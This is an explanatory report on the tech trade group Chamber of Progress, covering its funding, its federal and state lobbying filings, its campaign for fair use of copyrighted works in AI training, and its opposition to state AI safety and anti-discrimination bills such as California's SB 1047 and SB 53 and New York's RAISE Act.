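# Chamber of Progress on AI: Its Lobbying, Its Copyright Campaign and Its Stance on Federal Preemption of State Laws

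## What is Chamber of Progress, who pays for it, and what do its lobbying reports show?

Chamber of Progress is a US trade association for technology companies, based in McLean, Virginia. Firms in an industry pay a trade association to advance their shared interests by lobbying lawmakers, testifying at hearings, commenting on proposed regulations and talking to the press, often on matters where a single company would rather not stand alone. Chamber of Progress is tax-exempt as a business league under section 501(c)(6), so the limits on lobbying by charities don't apply to it. It calls itself center-left. Two better-known groups have similar names: the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a separate and much larger business lobby, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

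### The founder and the launch

Adam Kovacevich incorporated Chamber of Progress in November 2020 and announced it on March 29, 2021. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported that the group launched after the tech industry had lost the easy relations with Washington it enjoyed under President Obama, though the industry still agreed with much of what Democrats wanted to do.

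Kovacevich had worked for Democrats in Congress, including Senator Joe Lieberman, before spending 12 years at Google. There he ran the company's strategy during the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust investigation of 2011 to 2013, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's biography, *Adam Kovacevich*. He then headed government relations in North America and Asia Pacific for the scooter company Lime, according to *About Adam* on his website. Asked what "center-left" meant, he told The Hill that "we care about progressive goals, and we're not reflexively anti-business", as reported by the payments news site PYMNTS.

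His antitrust experience soon became useful. In August 2021 the group registered to lobby Congress in its own name. Chamber of Progress' *Lobbying Registration* does not mention AI and lists only two bills, both on antitrust: the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Ending Platform Monopolies Act. They would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products and from owning certain businesses that compete with their users.

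### Who pays

The group calls the companies that fund it corporate partners. The Washington Times (2021) reported that at the launch they included Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Uber, and PYMNTS also listed Grubhub, Lime, DoorDash, Instacart, Waymo and Zillow. Both of Kovacevich's previous private employers were among these first funders. Most of the companies sold goods, rides, meals or advertising through an app or a website, which is why the group's early work dealt with gig workers, online marketplaces and delivery fees.

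The list of partners has since come to include more AI companies. By October 2025 the partners named in press accounts, one of which Currier reposted on an ethics blog, included the chip maker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno, alongside Amazon, Apple and Google. Meta was by then a past partner, although some web pages still show it as a current one. Early in 2026 Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* listed OpenAI as a partner, along with Apple. The same article quotes Kovacevich as saying that if you had ever lobbied on technology, you had "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

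Partners pay Chamber of Progress, but Axios reported at its launch that they would have no board seat and no vote on what the group said. In its own profile in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*, the group says that partners have no vote or veto over its positions, that it does not speak for any individual company, and that it keeps to its principles when partners disagree.

The group does not disclose how much each company pays. Its total revenue, as reported from its tax returns, fell about 70 percent, from $29.9 million in 2022 to $8.6 million in 2023. In 2022 the backers of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act were pressing for a Senate vote, and the largest platforms had reason to spend heavily against the bill. That would explain the higher revenue that year, but the total does not show who gave the money or how the group spent it.

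### How to read an LD-2

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, anyone who lobbies the federal government above certain thresholds must register and then file a report, called an LD-2, every quarter. An organisation with lobbyists on its own staff files for itself and reports its expenses. An outside lobbying firm files a separate report for each client and reports its income from that client. Readers who confuse the two kinds of report will get the spending figures wrong.

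Chamber of Progress has used both routes. The U.S. Senate database lists the firm Avoq as working for it from April 2022, and its record for another firm, Corcoran Street Group, starts in March 2024. As an example, the table goes through Corcoran's report for the last quarter of 2024, which its lobbyist Brad Howard signed on January 21, 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2025).

| Lines | What the filer enters | Corcoran Street Group's report for Chamber of Progress |
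|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Names and addresses of filer and client, with identity numbers | Senate ID 401108306-59199: the first number is the firm's, the second the client's |
| 8–11 | Year and quarter; whether the report corrects an earlier one, ends the engagement or covers a quarter without activity | Fourth quarter of 2024, with a termination date of December 31, 2024 |
| 12–14 | Money: income for an outside firm (line 12), expenses and accounting method for an organisation with its own lobbyists (lines 13 and 14) | Line 12 applies, since Corcoran is an outside firm |
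| 15 | A three-letter code for a general issue area, with a fresh sheet for each | Ten codes, including SCI (science and technology), TAX and HOU (housing) |
| 16 | The specific issues and bills | AI comes up under two of the ten codes |
| 17 | Houses of Congress and agencies contacted | The House of Representatives, for all ten |
| 18 | The lobbyists, and any senior government posts they have held | Brad Howard and Alexander Blair |
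| 19 | Foreign entities with an interest in the issue | None |
| 20–28 | Changes to the client's details, lobbyists, issues, affiliates or foreign owners | None |
| 29 | Lobbyists' convictions for offenses such as bribery or fraud | None |

The text of line 16 is the most informative part of the form and a safer guide than the issue codes. Under the science code, Corcoran reported lobbying for the CREATE AI Act, a bill to set up a national pool of computing power, data and tools for AI researchers and students. It listed its other AI entry, support for the NO FAKES Act of 2024, under LAW, the code for law enforcement and crime. That bill would restrict computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness made without consent. Anyone who searched only the science and technology sheets would miss that entry.

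The rest of the report has little to do with AI. Five of the ten sheets carry the same entry, a briefing on the group's "Cost of Living Agenda", which covers housing, energy, health care and transport. Others deal with self-driving cars, cryptocurrency, child safety and privacy. Howard had been chief of staff to Representative Stephanie Murphy and communications director of the Blue Dog Coalition, a group of moderate House Democrats. That background suits a client looking for allies in that wing of the party.

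Older filings mention AI even less. *Lobbying Relationship*, a record in the lobbying database of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, links the group to antitrust bills and to a bill that would make online marketplaces verify information about sellers. Another ProPublica record lists the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let news publishers bargain jointly with platforms, and includes Steve Elmendorf, a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader, among the lobbyists.

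The group's quarterly federal lobbying spending for 2025 and 2026 remains unverified, as do any AI bills listed in its own reports for those years. Neither can be inferred from one outside firm's 2024 filing. Chamber of Progress (2025) announced on social media that Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi, the only lobbyist on its 2021 registration, had returned in September 2025 as vice president for US policy and government relations.

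### What the form leaves out

The Corcoran report is unusual because it repeatedly states that the firm lobbied "in support of" a bill. The law requires filers to name the issue and the bill, and most add nothing more, so an LD-2 usually doesn't show whether a lobbyist wanted a bill to pass, fail or change. Even when a filer states a side, the form has no room for the amendments it asked for.

The reported amounts are approximate. Filers round to the nearest $10,000, and ProPublica cautions that small engagements can go undisclosed, while some organisations include spending that does not belong in the total, such as money for lobbying state governments. Double counting is a bigger risk. Legis1's *Lobbying Organizations*, a ranking built from the federal filings, explains that an organisation's own figure covers work by its outside firms as well as its staff. If Chamber of Progress reports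 its expenses and Corcoran reports its income from Chamber of Progress, Corcoran's figure is already included in Chamber of Progress's total.

LD-2 reports do not cover state lobbying, which is a large gap for this group. The Virginia Public Access Project's page *Chamber of Progress* lists a director for the Northeast as the group's registered lobbyist in Virginia since October 2024. In California, its representatives appeared at hearings on at least six bills between June 24 and July 1, 2026, according to CalMatters' *Chamber Of Progress*. A trade association's report also excludes what its partners spend in their own names. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, counted more than $53 million in AI-related revenue for Washington lobbying firms in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, and named OpenAI among the biggest spenders.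 OpenAI thus reaches Congress both directly and through the group.

Chamber of Progress is one of many groups that lobby on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, searched federal disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence and found more than 3,500 people who had lobbied on it in 2025. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, puts the figure at exactly 3,570, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The number was flat from 2020 to 2022, then rose by 168 percent in three years. Lobbyists are counted if they mention AI even once in a year, so the figure measures how widely the subject has spread and is only weak evidence of how much work anyone did on it. Howard and Blair would both be counted for 2024 based on two entries out of ten.

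The similarly named U.S. Chamber of Commerce spent $71.2 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Legis1. That is more than twice the highest annual revenue Chamber of Progress has reported.

### The "front group" dispute

Critics attacked the group's claim to be progressive from the start. Sarah Miller of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, called it an "astroturf group", meaning a corporate campaign disguised as a popular movement. Jane Chung of Public Citizen called it "just a front group for advancing corporate interests in Washington". Senator Amy Klobuchar, who sponsored the Senate's main antitrust bill on platforms, told the group that it was really the tech companies' Chamber of Commerce. Critics on the right included the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, who dismissed it as crony capitalism. The group also had Democratic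 supporters, including Representative Ami Bera, who welcomed its help in shaping the party's technology policy.

The astroturf charge is weak if taken literally. An astroturf campaign hides its sponsors, and Chamber of Progress has named its partners and called itself an industry coalition since it launched. It is harder to tell whether those partners decide what it says.

At the end of April 2021, Politico published a leaked email in which a member of Google's public affairs staff asked Google employees to help find candidates for a job at Chamber of Progress. The email mentioned that the company was in "regular communication" with the group, and Politico called the relationship "fairly cozy". The email shows that Google helped with recruitment and kept in touch. Trade associations normally talk to their funders, however, and the email does not show Google choosing any of the group's positions.

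The group points to its rule against partner votes and vetoes, and its 2021 registration offers some support. Registrants must name any outside entity that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to their lobbying and takes part in it or controls it. The group named none. Because a false statement to Congress carries legal penalties, the registration deserves more weight than a statement on a website. Still, a company that pays its dues and stays out of the planning would not have to be named, however much it paid. Even without a veto, a partner can leave and take its money with it, as Meta did. Because individual payments are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much losing any one company would hurt the group.

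Chamber of Progress's positions are better evidence of its independence from its corporate partners than its rules are. In April 2021 it backed President Biden's proposal to raise corporate taxes to pay for infrastructure, which would have cost those partners money. It has also supported progressive taxation, national family leave, universal health care and two Democratic voting rights bills. A group that only spoke for Amazon and Google would not have needed to take these positions. Mother Jones' *An Ex-Google Lobbyist Who Backed Jim Jordan Is Leading Big Tech’s Bid* offered a less flattering explanation that fits the same facts, which is that the group would support the Democratic agenda to hold off regulation of technology companies.

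The group's positions on its partners' own businesses are better evidence for choosing between the two readings, and most of them support the critics. It fought the antitrust bills, opposed classifying California's ride and delivery app drivers as employees, and called Amazon workers' vote against a union in Alabama a "progressive story". But it also backed more money for the Federal Trade Commission to police privacy and data security and, according to Corcoran's report, supported the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, a national privacy standard that would have bound its partners.

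In 2021, Mike Lux of the progressive group American Family Voices made the narrower complaint that he saw no sign tech companies would put any "energy or money or muscle" behind progressive causes. The filings partly support his complaint. The 2021 registration lists no bill on taxes, family leave or voting rights. In the 2024 report, the TAX entry is the cost-of-living briefing and doesn't mention a tax increase, though the housing sheet includes support for a bill to fund local efforts to build more homes. Two documents three years apart are thin evidence, and a group can promote a cause in the press without hiring anyone to lobby for it.

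Despite its center-left label, Chamber of Progress asked the Trump administration in October 2025 to take the AI companies' side in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

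## How does it defend training AI on copyrighted works?

In its October 2025 request to the White House, Chamber of Progress repeated a legal argument it had been making for two years. Developers train a large language model by copying text in bulk and running it through the model, which learns statistical patterns in the language and can then write new text. Copying a protected work without permission normally infringes copyright. The group argues that copying for training is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without permission, so developers don't need to ask for permission or pay. Its partners Google, Midjourney and Suno have a direct stake in this argument because they are defendants in copyright suits.

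### From the Copyright Office to "Generate and Create"

The group set out its position in October 2023, in comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, which was studying AI. Chamber of Progress' *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023) lists the main points. The group argued that intermediate copying, in which a developer copies works while making a different product, "has always been fair use", and that training sets do not disrupt the market for current derivative works, such as adaptations. It also argued that artistic style should stay outside copyright and that Congress did not need to write new laws for AI.

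In June 2024 Chamber of Progress launched a public campaign, Generate and Create, to defend generative AI's training and output as fair use. According to a Hollywood Reporter article that Currier reposted, the campaign would show how artists use the technology and how it makes art easier to produce. Copyright exists to encourage creative work, so artists who use AI help the legal case in a way that the companies selling it cannot. David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reports that the group's lawyer Jess Miers, formerly of Google's public-policy team, worked on the campaign and led the group's defence of Midjourney against a lawsuit by artists.

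In October 2024, more than 10,500 creative professionals signed a statement against the unlicensed use of their work for training. In Chamber of Progress' *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024), Adam Eisgrau, who ran the group's copyright policy, replied that "a licensing regime for generative AI" would damage creativity, competition and existing law. He meant a requirement that developers get permission from copyright owners, and usually pay them, rather than a system of government licences for AI models.

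A month later the group opposed the TRAIN Act, a Senate bill to let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer had used their work. Eisgrau wanted Congress to wait for "more clarity from the courts", according to Chamber of Progress' *TRAIN Act Could Derail AI Innovation* (2024). But copyright holders who cannot find this out will struggle to bring the suits that would provide that clarity.

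### The four factors

Courts decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors together.

**Purpose and character of the use.** A use is more likely to be fair if it gives the copied material a new purpose, which courts call transformative, and less likely if it is commercial. This factor supports the group's case most. In August 2026 the group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights nonprofit, filed a joint brief in a suit by authors over the Mosaic language models. They compared training to how the novelist Naomi Novik learned her craft by writing fan fiction before publishing her own fantasy novels. Two federal judges in California, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, had already found training highly transformative in June 2025.

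The Copyright Office is more cautious. According to the law firm Mintz's (2025) summary of the Office's May 2025 report, training is rarely the ultimate purpose, so a court should also look at what the developer does with the finished model. If a company trains a model on novels to sell a tool that writes novels, its purpose is much closer to that of the original books.

Under the fair use factor that considers the nature of the work, novels, art and music get stronger protection than factual or functional works such as computer code. The group's lawyers at Constantine Cannon (2026) respond that AI systems use the unprotected factual elements of a work, not its specific expression. That is hard to accept in full for song lyrics, because the model trains on the choice and order of the words, which are the expression. However, courts seldom decide a case on this factor.

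Developers copy whole works, and copying that much would normally count against a fair use defence. Chamber of Progress relies on court decisions about intermediate copying, above all *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan entire books because users of its search tool saw only snippets. The defence therefore depends on what the model shows to users. Edward Lee (2025), a law professor who agrees with the rulings for Anthropic and Meta, told the Senate that a model that routinely reproduces protected works might fail the fair use test even at the training stage.

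In the Mosaic brief, the group cites new MIT research as confirmation that large models are unlikely to produce infringing works, because each training example matters less as the training set grows. The research concerns generated images, so it is weaker evidence for a case about language models.

Most of the current argument is about one factor, the effect on the market. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown any harm to their sales, but he also described how future plaintiffs could win. He reasoned that AI can flood the market with competing books and so reduce the value of the originals, even if no AI book resembles any of them. Lawyers call this market dilution, and the argument would help almost any author whose genre AI can imitate.

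Chamber of Progress rejects the theory. It argued in the Mosaic brief that if readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of a *Bridgerton* novel, the author Julia Quinn may lose money but has no legal claim unless the new books copy protected parts of hers. Seth Greenstein, a Constantine Cannon partner who wrote another brief for the group, said the theory would turn copyright into "an anti-competition law". Older case law favours the group, since courts have generally looked for a substitute that resembles a particular work. But Chhabria treated AI differently because those courts had never dealt with a tool that could produce so many rival works.

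Lost licence fees are the other possible market harm. The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and publishers, points to dozens of deals between AI companies and copyright owners as proof that a voluntary market works. It argues that AI companies pay for chips and cloud computing and should pay for works too. Chamber of Progress calls this reasoning circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already required a licence. It also doubts that licensing could work at the necessary scale. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds more than 9.5 petabytes of data, and a developer would have to find the owners of pages of every kind. Only a few companies could afford to try. The existing deals show that developers could license a good part of the most valuable material, but most are with news, academic and image companies that control large catalogues, so they don't resolve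 the problem of scale.

### The briefs for Anthropic

The group filed its brief supporting Anthropic in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, which music publishers brought in October 2023 over song lyrics. Anthropic has not lost that case, so Dayen is wrong to write that the company "ultimately lost". *Bartz*, a different suit brought by book authors, ended in a $1.5 billion settlement.

The publishers had asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have restricted Anthropic before any trial. Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, another technology trade association, urged the court to refuse and to wait for a full set of evidence before deciding the unsettled fair-use questions. Judge Eumi Lee denied the injunction in March 2025, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reported. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord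 Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), she found that the proposed order was too broad and was not needed to prevent irreparable harm. She did not decide whether training is fair use.

The group returned to the case in April 2026, with the start-up advocacy group Engine, to argue against the market-dilution theory. By then the publishers wanted a ruling that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs both in training and in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that the judge seemed open to the fair-use defence at a hearing on October 21. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't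 Get An Answer'*.

In early November a California federal judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend and refile, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Given the number of songs, this was probably a second suit, and the dismissal does not settle the first.

Chamber of Progress's defense of AI training also extends beyond fair use. In July 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) joined the group's brief in *Doe v. GitHub*, a case about whether AI developers violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) by removing information that identifies a work's owner. Winning on fair use would not necessarily protect developers from such a claim.

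### Why *Bartz* treated pirated books differently

In *Bartz*, Alsup considered each of Anthropic's uses of books separately. He found that training on them was fair use, because the model used them to produce new text and the authors did not allege that it had given users copies of their work. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, since it had paid for each copy and was only changing the format.

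Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent general library, whether or not it trained on them. Alsup refused to treat that as fair use because each pirated file replaced a copy Anthropic could have bought, and later using some of them for a transformative purpose did not excuse building the whole collection.

Chris Pedigo (2025) of Digital Content Next, a trade association of online publishers, writes in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech* that Alsup drew a bright line against all pirated material. According to the Mosaic brief's more exact account, Alsup doubted that copying from pirate sites could ever be fair, but said he did not need to decide the case on that rule.

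The group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want courts to reject any such rule. They argue that downloading a work for a transformative purpose is itself transformative. They compare a developer to a reporter who lies to get a politician's private papers, but whose revelations are still valuable to the public. They add that a strict test of where data came from would endanger research with open datasets, since developers used Common Crawl data to build at least 64 percent of the language models published between 2019 and 2023. This last argument is persuasive for a researcher who uses an archive someone else compiled, but much less so for a company that downloads millions of books from known pirate sites and keeps them.

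### The October 2025 filing

The settlement in *Bartz* made damages the group's most urgent concern. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked which federal rules were holding back AI, and the group replied in October 2025 with a letter to the office's director, Michael Kratsios. It asked first for a change in the government's role in court and then for a change in the law.

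For the first, it asked President Trump for an executive order directing the Justice and Commerce departments to enter AI copyright suits as parties or by filing briefs. The departments would support fair use for training, oppose certifying large classes of plaintiffs and contest "heavily compounded" statutory damages, in the words quoted by Bloomberg Law. Statutory damages are sums per infringed work that owners can claim without proving their actual loss. Dayen adds that the group thought such damages violated the constitutional right to due process.

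For the second, the group wanted the White House to draft a bill for Congress to take up in 2026. It would limit damages under both the Copyright Act and the DMCA. The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of getting around a technical lock, and a court can triple the sum for repeat offenders. A developer that copied the same song from YouTube several times could therefore owe damages for each copy.

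Complete Music Update's *After Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement, big tech takes aim at statutory damages* (2025) quotes the group's argument that Congress designed statutory damages half a century ago for "discrete acts" and never expected anyone to apply them to millions of works at once. It also argued that when owners can combine those claims in a class action, developers settle out of fear and the courts never decide the fair-use question. *Bartz* only partly fits this account. Alsup had already ruled on training when Anthropic settled, though the settlement prevented an appeals court from reviewing his ruling.

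The group estimated the industry's possible liability at up to $1.5 trillion, which it called "an existential risk". It reached that figure by multiplying the highest statutory award by 10 million works. Using the lower awards the Copyright Act allows, or the rate Anthropic paid, gives much lower totals.

| Amount per work | Where the amount comes from | Total for 10 million works |
|---|---|---|
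| $750 | Ordinary statutory minimum | $7.5 billion |
| About $3,100 | Anthropic's settlement | About $31 billion |
| $30,000 | Statutory maximum without wilful infringement | $300 billion |
| $150,000 | Statutory maximum for wilful infringement | $1.5 trillion |

The top figure assumes that every infringement was wilful, that courts always award the maximum and that all 10 million works qualify. Many works don't qualify, because owners can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered the work in time. Anthropic's seven million pirated files included about 482,000 eligible books. Statutory damages for those books would have been between about $360 million and $72 billion, so Anthropic paid roughly four times the minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. The trillion-dollar figure is a poor forecast, but even the risk of owing $72 billion is enough to make a company settle a case it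 might have won.

Other trade groups, including CCIA (2025) and TechNet, had already asked an appeals court in August 2025 to review Alsup's decision to let the authors sue as a class, warning that it threatened the growth of the whole AI industry.

In its October letter, Chamber of Progress asked the government to argue for fair use in court, where judges could still disagree. That is Bloomberg Law's account, and the passages that Complete Music Update quotes support it. Pedigo described the letter more broadly, as a request for the White House to declare all AI training lawful. Pedigo is right about the result the group hoped for, but an executive order could not have produced it alone.

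The writer Cory Doctorow told Dayen that copying works temporarily to analyse them does not infringe copyright, which is close to the group's own view, but that pirating e-books "obviously" does. He thought the group was trying to conflate the two. The damages section of the letter supports his view, because the *Bartz* settlement was compensation for piracy, and a general cap on damages would protect pirates as well as developers who acquired their books lawfully. The group did not respond to Dayen's request for comment, but it later argued in the Mosaic brief that the source of a copy should not decide whether a use is fair. Doctorow's former employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, co-signed the brief.

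In its reply to the same White House request, the Copyright Alliance asked the government to leave fair use to the courts. It noted that OpenAI, Google and CCIA had all told the Copyright Office in 2023 that existing law was adequate. Chamber of Progress had said much the same. It still supported fair use in 2025, but by then it also wanted Congress to rewrite the penalties. Steve Bannon and other conservatives sent their own letter of objection in December 2025.

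### What the Justice Department adopted

On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the combined copyright suits against OpenAI, which by then was a partner of Chamber of Progress. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes the filing as apparently the first direct federal intervention in the AI training cases. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) includes the full text, which readers can compare with what the group had asked for.

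| The group's request | The department's response |
|---|---|
| An executive order sending the Justice and Commerce departments into the suits | The Justice Department filed alone, under an existing statute, and cited no such order |
| Support for fair use in training | Full support for training on text; outputs left to case-by-case review |
| Emphasis on national AI goals | Arguments about national security, competitiveness and foreign rivals |
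| Opposition to large plaintiff classes | None |
| A challenge to compounded statutory damages | One footnote, saying that rare infringing outputs would not justify "massive liability" |
| A bill to limit damages | No proposal; any rewriting of copyright principles left to elected representatives |

The department thus supported fair use, as requested, but did not address most of the rest of the request. It treated the collection of training data, the training itself and the model's outputs as separate stages and took a position only on training, which leaves out the piracy over which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Its view of market dilution is almost identical to the group's. It called Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed" and said that by his logic Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories to learn from them, would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published. It was more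 careful on licensing, warning that fees would favour the largest technology companies but taking no position on whether licensing was feasible.

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag thought the Justice Department mostly got it right in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026). His agreement is not surprising, since Chamber of Progress cites his work on licensing in its Mosaic brief, but it shows that the argument has support outside the industry.

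The statement came ten months after the group's letter, but the timing does not prove that the letter influenced it. The department did not cite the letter, and the administration already leaned this way. In July 2025, three months before the group wrote, Trump had said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book, and the group quoted those remarks back to him. CCIA also made similar arguments in response to the same White House request. The department did not adopt the group's more unusual requests, such as opposing class actions.

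The statement also does not bind the court. The department filed it as the OpenAI suits were approaching summary judgment, a ruling without a trial (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, 2026). The suits were still pending in November (Authors Alliance, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026).

On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's case summaries when it trained a rival legal search tool on them, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The judges distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the decision does not settle the OpenAI suits or *Concord*. But it undercuts Chamber of Progress's 2023 claim that intermediate copying has always been fair use, and copyright owners can cite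 it against developers that train on their work to compete with them directly.

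## Which state AI and deepfake bills has it opposed or backed?

In May 2023, before its copyright campaign began, Chamber of Progress wrote to the Senate subcommittee that questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that week. It asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law as a guardrail for AI and urged senators to protect people from discriminatory models, according to its *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*. After the hearing, Kovacevich said that lawmakers had an early sense of the risks but "less vision for the positive difference AI can make". State legislators have since proposed many such guardrails, and the group has opposed most of the bills on which it has a documented position.

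### Government licences for AI models

Some senators at the Altman hearing suggested requiring licences for AI tools. The group mentioned the idea in its statement without taking a side. A year later, however, in a comment to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, Chamber of Progress (2024) warned against burdening the makers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products) with "excessive licensing requirements", compulsory audits or large fines. It said that small firms and start-ups could not bear such costs and that the threat of penalties would deter their investors.

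The word "excessive" leaves room for a lighter licence, but the rest of the comment suggests the group had little interest in one. It wanted regulators to assess how much risk a new model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and to address that added risk narrowly. It also rejected the European Union's AI Act as a blueprint, citing Apple's decision to hold back its Apple Intelligence features in Europe. That was a poor example, because Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

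### Safety rules for the most powerful models

The group's biggest state fight was over California's SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The version the group attacked in March 2024 would have required developers to determine, before training a very powerful model, that the model would have no "hazardous capability", and to certify this to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Developers would also have had to account for what outside experts could make the model do by modifying it later.

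In its letter to the state senate's judiciary committee, Chamber of Progress (2024) said the bill should have dealt with "problematic users" or problematic applications instead of regulating developers. It dismissed the sponsors' fears as nightmare scenarios with no basis in reality. It did praise one part of the bill, CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

The group's best argument was that developers can't easily make an honest promise about a model's capabilities before training it, because they learn what it can do largely by testing it. Open-source developers also can't control how others retrain a model once they release it. The claim that the bill favoured incumbents is less convincing. The group objected that the developer of an original model would have to report safety incidents involving versions that other companies derived from it. But the California Senate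 Judiciary Committee described the bill as a set of guardrails for the most powerful models, and the companies that train those are mostly large.

Chamber of Progress' campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that perjury carries up to four years in prison. It also argued that the bill amounted to unconstitutional prior restraint (censorship before publication) because courts have treated computer code as speech. The prison warning was overdone, since perjury requires a knowingly false statement and a developer who made an honest misjudgement would not have committed it.

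Sen. Scott Wiener answered that the bill only put into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other leaders (CalMatters, 2024). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called its approach "very sensible" in a statement released by Wiener's office. On August 28, 2024, with the Assembly about to vote, Chamber of Progress and seven other organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In their letter, quoted in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (Chamber of Progress, 2024), they called harms such as mass-casualty weapons "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". Newsom vetoed the bill and asked experts to propose something better.

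Wiener's next attempt, SB 53 of 2025, met many of these objections. It required no certificate before training. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but the state would not set standards for their contents. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and employees who raised concerns would get legal protection. Late amendments removed independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but the bill still included CalCompute.

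Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed it and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as outright opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA said they would drop their opposition if lawmakers amended the bill. The committee did not print the group's reasons, and it cautioned that some organisations might not have updated their positions to reflect the latest amendments. The bill exempted small companies from its heaviest duties, so concern for start-ups cannot explain much of the opposition. Anthropic supported the bill because it would formalise what leading developers already did and stop competitors from quietly abandoning their safety programmes. Newsom signed it, and it has been in force since January 2026.

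New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, was a similar bill with harsher penalties. It would have required the largest developers to adopt safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Chamber of Progress signed a joint letter against an earlier version, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signatories objected to annual independent audits and to liability for what other people did with a model. They also warned that developers might need official approval before releasing or significantly updating a model. This is the closest Chamber of Progress has come to opposing a licence in an actual bill. The California committee's description of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 does not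 include an approval requirement.

The letter emphasized New York's 2,000 AI start-ups. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) said the RAISE Act targeted companies with the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Meta. CCIA signed the New York letter and, in the same year, complained that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers. The RAISE Act became law in a softer form. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

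### Discrimination, chatbots and automated bosses

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, requires AI developers and companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to guard against discrimination. The group had raised the problem of discriminatory models with the Senate, but in a letter to Colorado's AI task force, Chamber of Progress (2025) called the law deeply flawed and asked for at least a delay. The letter is dated December 17, 2025, but it was online by January 2025, so the group probably wrote it in December 2024.

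The group said it condemned discrimination but thought that Colorado's civil rights laws already applied to algorithms. If those laws left gaps, it wanted separate rules for each sector. It argued that any definition of AI would also cover ordinary software, and that stricter rules online would encourage companies to discriminate offline. Consumer and labour groups, by contrast, were urging the task force to close what they saw as loopholes. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, which met the group's minimum request.

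In the letter, the group accepts that lawmakers may need to act on discrimination, which gives its position some substance. But it does not propose a rule for any sector, so it is hard to tell what the group would have supported.

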